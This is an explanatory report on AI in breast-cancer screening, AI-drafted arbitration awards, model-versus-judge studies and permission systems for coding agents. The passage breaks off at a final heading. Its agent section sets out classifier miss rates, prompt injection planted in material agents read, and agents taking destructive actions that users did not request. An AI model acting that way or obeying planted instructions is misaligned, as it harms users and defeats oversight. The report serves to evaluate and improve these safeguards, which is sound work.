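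The "normal" tag may lead radiologists to miss some cancers. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software also considered normal. At that rate, they would have found 36 among the tagged scans in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomised, but the pattern is what one would expect if radiologists looked less carefully at tagged scans.

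PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The comparison group therefore received more of the suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data to account for each scan's tag and the radiologists who read it.

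| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment accounts for more than half of the difference in detection and reverses the result on recalls. It is reasonable, and the findings held up in several checks, but the adjustment can correct only for recorded factors. If a radiologist switched viewers because a scan looked odd in a way the tag didn't capture, the two groups would still differ. The study also had no results on interval cancers, and some of its authors work for Vara. The study is good evidence that the safety net finds cancers in ordinary practice, but MASAI is much better evidence of how much difference AI makes.

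### Learning when to rely on the AI

MASAI and PRAIM both used cut-offs set in advance. CoDoC, a system published by Google researchers in 2023, learns the cut-offs from past cases. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, but not the scan itself. It then finds the scores at which the AI has done better than the clinic and leaves new cases with those scores to the AI. The rest go to the normal clinical workflow, which in British screening means two readers and, if necessary, an arbitrator. This is the deferral calculation from earlier, with the clinic's error rate estimated separately for each range of scores.

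Suppose that the AI made fewer mistakes than the clinic on past scans it scored below 0.1, while the clinic did better on those scored between 0.1 and 0.6. CoDoC would let the AI clear the first group and would send the second to radiologists. In a test on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. However, the test used old records, so it did not affect any patient's care. Eisemann and colleagues also point out that if only the AI finds an old scan suspicious, no doctor will have followed it up, so it is often uncertain whether the patient had cancer.

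Vara tested the approach behind PRAIM on 1,193,197 past mammography exams, according to Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads*. In PRAIM itself, radiologists received the software's confident assessments as advice rather than as decisions.

CoDoC treats the clinic as a single alternative to the AI, although some doctors are better than others and not all of them are available. *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) addresses this for glaucoma, an eye disease. The router decides whether to defer a case and, if so, which available expert should review it. It counts a missed case as worse than a false alarm, limits the total number of deferrals and adds a penalty for sending every hard case to the same specialist. On 899 test images from three collections, it reduced the combined burden of errors and reviews compared with using the AI alone.

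That test was partly artificial, because one of the collections had no expert decisions and another had only experts' outlines of parts of the eye. The design's default is also worrying, because the AI's answer stands when no expert is available, even for a case the router would otherwise have deferred. In a hospital, the patient would usually be better off waiting a few days for an expert.

Punzi and colleagues surveyed 63 papers on learning to defer, so many methods are available. A fixed cut-off still has advantages in a large trial, because everyone involved can understand it and it doesn't change while researchers are measuring its effects.

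### Letting AI clear scans alone

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show why some researchers want AI to read some scans alone. The last column is based on the team's assumption that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, and it counts two readings for each scan with a score of 10.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
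|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | 102 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 33 minutes |

A radiologist reading low-risk scans spends 102 hours to find one cancer. On the estimate above, the radiologist could find two in that time by giving ordinary scans a second reading. If AI alone cleared the low-risk scans, a programme that screens a million women a year would save about 15,000 hours of reading but miss about 150 cancers that a radiologist would have found. The figure of 150 is based on only six cases, so the true number could plausibly be between 55 and 330.

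Researchers in Spain have tested this design on 31,301 women. According to France's Institut national du cancer, every scan went through ordinary double reading and, in parallel, a second process in which the AI cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer detected.

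But clearing a scan can't find a cancer, so the gain must have come from the help that radiologists received with the other scans. A programme could have that help and still keep a reader for the low-risk scans, so the right comparison is between AI support with and without that reader. Eisemann and colleagues came close to this comparison when they recalculated PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. The AI group's lead in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls fell by 15%. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional scans. Using AI to decide which scans a radiologist reads would have saved about 70% of the reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

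The losses are therefore small but hard to accept. Canada's visa software can only approve applications, so only people can make the more harmful mistake, a wrong refusal. But AI that clears scans on its own can give a wrong all-clear, which is usually far worse than an unnecessary recall. A woman whose scan is cleared also has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

Some of the losses are avoidable. Among MASAI scans with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls followed symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme without readers for low-risk scans would need a way to send every case with a reported symptom to a person, similar to the free-text field on German tax returns.

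The programme would also have to keep checking what a "low risk" score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same software. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system on live scans at 12 British sites and found that the scans differed from the earlier test data and the threshold needed adjusting. Random audits would be slow to reveal such a problem. In the programme with a million women, reading 5% of the cleared scans would find only seven or eight cancers a year. Watching for sudden changes in the share of scans at each score would be quicker, though it wouldn't show how many cancers the AI missed.

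It is unsettled who would be liable for a tumour missed by software alone. If a radiologist misses a tumour, a court can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If no radiologist read the mammogram, the claim might be against the manufacturer, the hospital or whoever set the threshold. In the EU, an all-clear from software alone might also fall under the stricter conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions based on health data. Lång and colleagues describe leaving the final decision to radiologists as a practical way to meet existing legal requirements.

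Radiologists could also lose skill, as some evidence suggests doctors have in colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where AI has the strongest evidence of benefit. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

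Training may be the bigger difficulty in breast screening. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. If AI clears three quarters of the scans and one experienced person reads most of the rest, it is unclear where newcomers will get that experience. Programmes could have trainees read some of the cleared scans, which would also serve as an audit, but this would use up some of the time saved.

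*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. It covers research only up to 2025, so it leaves out the Spanish trial, which strengthens the case for AI-only clearance. However, that trial was much smaller than MASAI, and radiologists still read every scan.

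### Trials and programmes in late 2026

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that Britain's health service had started recruiting for EDITH, the largest trial so far, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. The trial will cost £10 million and run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

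The EDITH trial tests at 30 sites whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). One radiologist would still read even the lowest-risk scans. Eisemann and colleagues report that in an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Replacing the second reader may save less than half of the reading time, because people still have to settle disagreements. In a simulation with Google's system, it saved 32%.

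Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, which also mentions randomised trials in Norway and Australia. The region around Copenhagen introduced a design similar to MASAI's in 2021. One radiologist reads the scans that AI rates as likely to be normal and two read the others, so AI clears no scan alone. In the press release, Gommers said that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

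In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service is exploring AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. But radiographers take the scans that radiologists read, so software that only reads scans would do little to ease that shortage.

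## AI drafts in arbitration and judging

No later event shows whether a court or an arbitrator was right about who broke a contract, whereas a screening programme can compare its readings with the cancers that appear later. The main safeguard is that a person has considered both sides and given reasons. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering a process in which AI drafts those reasons. The AAA is a large non-profit provider of arbitration, a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let a neutral person settle their dispute. The decision, called an award, is usually binding.

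### How the AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI Arbitrator on its own past awards in construction cases. Suppose a tiler bills a homeowner $18,000 for extra work. Their contract required written approval for extras, and the tiler has only an email that reads "fine, go ahead". Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the tiler files a short account of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers the fees of the AAA and the human arbitrator. The homeowner then has 10 business days to agree to the process. If the homeowner declines, the AAA refunds the money, and the case goes to the ordinary procedure if the contract provides for AAA arbitration.

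If the homeowner agrees, the tiler submits evidence and arguments, the homeowner answers and the tiler may reply. The rules and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page about the tool, divide the rest of the work like this:

| Step | What the AI does | What the parties may change | What the human arbitrator may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | They confirm or correct the summaries | May step in to direct the AI |
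| Case overview | Summarises the positions and main issues, with a timeline | They comment, for the arbitrator to read | Takes the comments into account |
| Analysis | Summarises and then analyses each main issue | Nothing, and they never see the analyses | Edits the summaries and gives the AI feedback on the analyses |
| Draft award | Proposes an outcome with brief reasons, including any damages and costs | Nothing, and they never see the draft | Approves, edits or rewrites any part |
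| Final award | Nothing | Within 10 business days, they may ask for corrections | Corrects slips of typing or arithmetic, but can't reconsider the decision |

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national list. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AI picks somebody else.

The parties' check should catch a summary that leaves out the tiler's email, but it can't catch a mistake in the legal analysis. In many American states, an owner who encourages extra work can lose the right to insist on written approval. If the AI summarises the email correctly but overlooks this principle, only the human arbitrator can correct the mistake. In an ordinary arbitration, the parties don't normally see a draft award either, but the arbitrator has to work through the evidence to write one.

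The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says on its web page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the rules, however, both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which a person then reviews, revises as needed and issues. The two statements are compatible, but the rules describe the arbitrator's position better, since he or she receives a proposed winner and a proposed sum. The consent clause in the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) lacked the words "revising as needed", although arbitrators could already rewrite any part of a draft.

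The rules don't require arbitrators to form their own view before they see the AI's. They also have little time. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. If an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour receives $1,600 of the fee, that pays for four hours of work, which is probably enough to read the tiler's contract, emails and invoices, but not a few hundred pages of site reports.

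### Why the AAA began with documents

The AAA started so narrowly because it already had past construction awards to train on and because a small, uniform set of cases made the system easier to test, according to its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Its leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) says the tool is "not yet" suited to complex or subjective cases, and describes the eligible ones as having no live witnesses or complex factual issues. An essay on the AAA's site, *The AI Arbitrator*, adds that without live witnesses, nobody has to worry about AI deciding whom to believe.

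A documents-only case can still depend on whose account is true. Suppose the tiler submits a written statement that the homeowner approved the extra tiles by phone, and the homeowner submits one denying that the call took place. The rules allow written statements, so this is a documents-only case, but the outcome depends on which of them is lying or has forgotten. An arbitrator at a hearing could question both about what else they discussed. Under the AI rules, neither the AI nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside the submissions. The AAA can remove a case that doesn't suit the platform, but the rules don't expressly let the arbitrator do so. A better boundary would exclude cases whose outcome depends on a disputed fact that the documents don't settle, and would let the arbitrator send them to an ordinary hearing.

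The official limits on AI arbitration had hardly changed by the middle of 2026. The AAA had planned to add other kinds of dispute later in the year, but in June its article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* still described a documents-only process. The technology has spread further as a forecasting tool. The law firm Dechert reported in April that the AAA's Resolution Simulator would produce simulated decisions for commercial as well as construction disputes. One party can use it alone to see how a case might go, and the result is not binding.

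### Use and savings so far

As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had not produced an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One reason is that both sides have to agree to use it, either in their contract or after a dispute has begun. Once in a dispute, a homeowner who expects to lose has little reason to choose the faster procedure.

The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower than in ordinary documents-only cases. Its leaflet, dated the month before the launch, attributes similar figures to "early testing", so they can't come from paying customers' cases. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA also said that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a cut of 40–50%. The rules allow 10 business days for the homeowner to agree, 10 for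 each of the three submissions and 5 for the award. That comes to 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the time for the parties' comments, so cases will finish within 45 days only if people file early.

A more useful figure would be how often arbitrators change the outcome of a draft, but the AAA's descriptions of the tool don't include it. The AAA could also have a second arbitrator decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the draft, and compare the awards.

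### When the signer has not decided

Without such a procedure, an arbitrator's use of AI can lead a court to annul the award, as happened in Quebec. A sole arbitrator had used AI to write his award in a dispute between an association of care homes and the province's health agency. Every legal citation in it was invented, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside on 22 April 2026, in the first publicly known case of a court doing so because of AI-generated reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, so the court found that the arbitrator had in effect delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

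The court relied on the old principle that whoever decides a case must hear it, which Sookman (2026) traces to each party's right to be heard by the person who will decide. It didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. The arbitrator got caught only because the citations were false. If the AI had cited real cases, he could have read just as little of the file and nobody would have had an obvious way to prove it. Better models therefore remove the most visible evidence that an arbitrator signed a draft carelessly, though they also make such carelessness less harmful.

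American courts have not settled whether they can overturn an award because the arbitrator used AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough.

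A California bill, SB 574, would generally forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The AAA opposed the bill. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argued that it would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. This seems right if an AI's "preliminary decision" counts as part of the decision-making, though the AAA could answer that the arbitrator remains free to reject that decision.

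On 30 September 2026 the governor signed a group of AI laws that included limits on the use of AI in legal practice (Law360, *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*). SB 574 was probably among them, although GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a summary checked two days later, still lists it as a proposed law. According to that summary, arbitrators must take full responsibility for an award whether or not AI helped them. Horton expects that federal arbitration law could override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration.

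Judges have fewer formal procedures for AI drafts, but many already use AI. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal spoke publicly in 2023 about using it to help draft judgments (Avery, 2026). In a survey that Althouse (2026) quotes from the Washington Post, more than 60% of American judges who responded had used AI in their work. Althouse asks what "used" covers, which matters because some uses are easier to check than others. One Texas judge in the article has AI prepare a chronology that would take a law clerk up to an hour. A chronology is easy to check against the file. A draft judgment is harder to check because it also includes a suggested weighing of the facts, which a judge can't simply look up.

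### Giving models and judges the same case

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have tested how language models decide cases that other researchers had earlier given to human judges. For their first experiment, Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Thirty-one US federal judges had already decided it. There were four versions, which combined two changes:

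- the materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically;
- the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or conflicted with it.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges responded to sympathy but not noticeably to precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved more like the model. With about eight judges for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges, so it is better evidence that sympathy affected them than that precedent didn't.

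The 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a case about a car accident involving more than one state, in which the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had designed the case and given it to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. Some judges received a fixed rule for choosing the law, and others received a standard that required weighing the connections to each state. The researchers also varied which side was more sympathetic.

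GPT-5 followed the law in every case, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges followed it 52% of the time overall, little better than a coin toss. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 30 judges in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of over 20 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a rule helps human judges.

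The score of 100% comes from variations on a single problem and measures agreement with the answer the researchers considered correct. That is a fair test when a standard points clearly to one state, but many disputes reach court because reasonable lawyers disagree about what the standard requires. In those disputes, the score does not show that models follow the standard "every time", because nobody has established what following it would mean.

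### Consistency, or a failure to make exceptions

According to a newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the judges' response to sympathy in the war crimes study may reveal their fallibility or their superior wisdom.

One reason to see judges' departures from the law as fallibility is that two people who did the same thing should get the same verdict, and neither should lose because the other's lawyer found a more touching story. A builder who knows how an arbitrator will treat an unsigned change order can also settle without paying for an arbitration. *Silicon Formalism* strengthens this reading. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges in the car accident case, so sympathy can't easily explain why about half of them departed from the law. Choice of law is a technical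 subject, and many probably just got it wrong, though some may have thought one state's law fairer.

The argument for wisdom is that a rule also covers cases its writers didn't foresee, such as the guest in brand-new shoes in the flat where the owner bans shoes. A judge who never departs from the wording will be consistent but will sometimes reach absurd decisions. Posner has used his own results to argue for keeping human judges. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgement instead of trying to replicate it.

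However, a defendant's charm is a poor example of a reason for an exception. It has no bearing on whether he committed a war crime, and a judge who let it decide the appeal would be unlikely to admit so in a written judgment. Departing from the law is wise only if the judge can state the reason openly and would apply it to the next person too. Neither experiment varied a fact that could provide such a reason. A better test would give models and judges pairs of cases that differ either in something irrelevant, such as how likeable a party is, or in something that defeats the purpose of the rule, such as the new shoes. A good judge should respond only to the second kind of difference. So far, the results show that these models resist irrelevant facts better than judges do, but not that they ignore relevant ones.

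Agreement with other judges doesn't show that a model's decisions are right either. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared prison sentences and found that every model deviated less from the judges' average than the judges did. Suppose five judges would give the same offender 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. Their average is 4 years, and they are on average 1.2 years away from it. A program that always added a year to the average would be only one year away, so it would look more accurate than the judges despite being too harsh in every case. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and uses the average as a conservative benchmark. Its result is decent evidence that using models would make sentences depend less on which judge an offender gets.

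Consistency also changes who suffers from mistakes. If judges wrongly decide 10% of 1,000 cases for unrelated reasons, 100 people lose unfairly. A model that makes only 50 mistakes is better overall, but all 50 may affect the same kind of people, such as tradespeople whose customers approve work by text message. An appeal court could correct this pattern with one ruling if somebody noticed it. Pruss and Allen dispute the broader claim that language models will make judging more objective in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Somebody still has to choose the model and word the question, and a consistent answer can hide how much depended on those choices.

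### Whether an accountable person should decide anyway

Even if models turn out to be more accurate than judges, including on exceptions, many people would still want a person to decide whether somebody goes to prison. They may feel that the prisoner is owed a hearing by someone who can understand what a prison sentence means and who must answer for the decision afterwards. The Quebec court based the legitimacy of a decision on the decision-maker's own reasoning, not on a justification supplied from outside. In its June article, the AAA makes the related argument that AI lacks the professional responsibility and institutional accountability of a human arbitrator.

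The best reply is that accountability doesn't help the people who lose because of it. If human arbitrators wrongly decide 8% of 1,000 disputes and a model would wrongly decide 5%, insisting on human arbitrators means 30 more disputes are wrongly decided. It would be hard to tell someone who wrongly lost $18,000 in one of them that this was necessary so that a person could be responsible. People already accept this reasoning for lifts and medicines, where those who design, test and approve the product are responsible for it. The AAA or a court that chose a model could likewise publish its error rates, pay for its mistakes and withdraw it.

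Human decision-makers can also be less answerable than the argument assumes. Under the AAA's AI rules, the arbitrator can't reconsider the merits after the award, and the parties can't sue the arbitrator or call him or her to testify. Parties don't always feel heard by human judges, either. When Bridget McCormack, now the AAA's president, was chief justice of Michigan, she reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence (Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*). The AI Arbitrator at least lets the tiler correct a summary of the tiler's case, which judges rarely do. And some people who can't afford a lawyer, or can't wait for a crowded court, currently get no decision at all.

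This reply is strong for the tiler's dispute, because both sides can choose the procedure, they broadly agree on what a correct decision would be, and all they can lose is money. It is much weaker for a custody case, where the child has not consented and "more accurate" has no clear meaning because the dispute is partly about what makes a good childhood. Somebody has to choose between those values, and people can vote out, appeal against or argue with a judge or legislature in ways they can't with a model. In criminal sentencing, the state also uses force against someone who never agreed to the procedure, which gives that person a stronger claim to an explanation from whoever chose the punishment.

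None of this justifies paying a person only to sign the AI's draft. An arbitrator who approves a draft without reading the file adds cost and delay without hearing the parties, and would struggle to explain the decision. If the person is there for accountability, they need enough time to master the case and should be able to defend the award without referring to the AI. If they are there for accuracy, the organisation should test whether their changes improve the drafts, and drop the review if they don't.

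Consent may become the hardest part. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend the AI Arbitrator eventually to consumer and employment disputes. A builder and a developer can negotiate over an arbitration clause, but an employee usually has to accept the contract's clause or turn down the job. An employee who agreed on the first day of work to let AI make a preliminary decision has given much weaker consent than a homeowner who chooses it after seeing the tiler's bill.

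## Approval of actions by software agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and uses the result to choose the next one. A person who gives an agent a task consents once, as a homeowner does when agreeing to AI-led arbitration, but the homeowner consents to a procedure with published steps, while the agent's steps have not yet been listed.

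Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The agent might read 60 files, run the tests a dozen times, delete a directory of old output and publish the fix to the team's shared copy of the code. With searches and failed attempts, this could easily come to 200 actions. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take the programmer 100 minutes, which may be longer than fixing the bug by hand.

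### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and adds that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, but these percentages alone are weak evidence for that. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve 97% of them, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

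An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and each saw one request whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command. The automatic system judged the same commands.

| | System blocked it | System allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the system caught 89%. If both had checked each command, they would have stopped only six more than the system did alone. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were in a test environment and had little to lose, so a programmer protecting a live customer database would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

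A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

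Anthropic, which collected these figures, interprets them as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but manual approval was the default at the time. Some of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste, according to a passage of the study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Interrupting works well for edits, which the user can undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a directory.

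### Lists, a classifier and the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in March 2026, and it became the default for individual and team subscribers in August. As Anthropic's *Permission modes* described it in November, each action goes through a fixed order, with a few exceptions:

1. The user's or organisation's own rules can allow the action, forbid it or require the agent to ask.
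2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files, and edit those in the project folder, without a review. Edits to some sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, still need one.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.
4. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

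Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. Many users had written such rules for convenience, but these rules would have let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, and removes the contents of files and web pages because these may contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that job number or made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

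### False alarms and misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second reasons through the same material more carefully. Anthropic tested them on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 52 actions from employees' sessions | 1,000 generated attempts |
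| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would prevent about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it allowed. A needless block usually means only that the agent has to try again, but the blocks add up. With the first stage alone, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would run into about 17 blocks, close to the limit at which the system starts asking the user again.

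The 17% represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, so its 6.6% is probably too optimistic for new cases. If an agent attempts six dangerous actions over a year and the misses are unrelated, a 17% miss rate gives a 67% chance that at least one gets through.

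The later results are encouraging but don't show whether the 17% figure has improved. The system missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers, but that experiment used clearly dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system with invented attacks, and the system's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

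Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer team's sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with just 26 actions each would include a block even if every action were harmless.

### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a sandbox, an area where the agent can edit project files and run commands but can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. A separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow actions outside it.

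In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have been asked about each of the other 720. An automated reviewer instead approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real ones, but the test sets are too different to say which is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong project file in it. OpenAI has also described a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

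Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the company Trajectory Labs, which planted hostile instructions in material that the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even with the permission checks off, so the result is due more to the models than to the approval systems. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

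### Reversibility, reach and authorisation

Both systems consider whether an action can be undone, whether it reaches beyond the user's own files and whether the user authorised it. For the invoice fault, Claude Code's default rules work out roughly like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Does it reach beyond the user's files? | Did "fix the fault" authorise it? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
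| Reading a project file | Nothing to undo | No | Yes | Runs without review |
| Running the tests | Usually | Only if they use a shared system | Yes | The classifier allows it, unless a user's rule already has |
| Deleting a directory that was there before | Only if there is another copy | Perhaps not | Doubtful | The classifier blocks it if the loss would be permanent |
| Publishing the corrected code to the team's repository | Partly, but colleagues may already have used it | Yes | Unclear | The classifier allows it, unless it would expose secrets or overwrite the shared history |

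The last row has changed since March, when the default rules blocked publishing straight to a project's main version. By November they allowed it, though a user can still require the agent to ask first.

Software can often check whether an action can be undone and how far its effects reach, since these are mostly questions of fact. Before a command that would discard any unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private repository.

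The wording of a command may not reveal what it does. Programmers often use "make clean" to delete temporary files, but each project defines what the command deletes. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example where it also deletes the source code. They built 102 tasks with similar hidden damage, and 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode. They then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in a disposable copy and shows a reviewing model what changed. The share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%, and the system wrongly blocked only 2% of otherwise identical harmless tasks.

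Wu and colleagues used cheaper models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so 62.7% isn't the failure rate of the product as Anthropic sells it. The comparison is still fair because both versions used the same models. In a related test, a reviewer that received predicted changes prevented at least as much harm as one that received the observed changes, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, while the other blocked 1%. Running the command first also has a limit. Nobody can take back a message sent from the copy, so the copy had no network connection.

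### What "clean up" authorises

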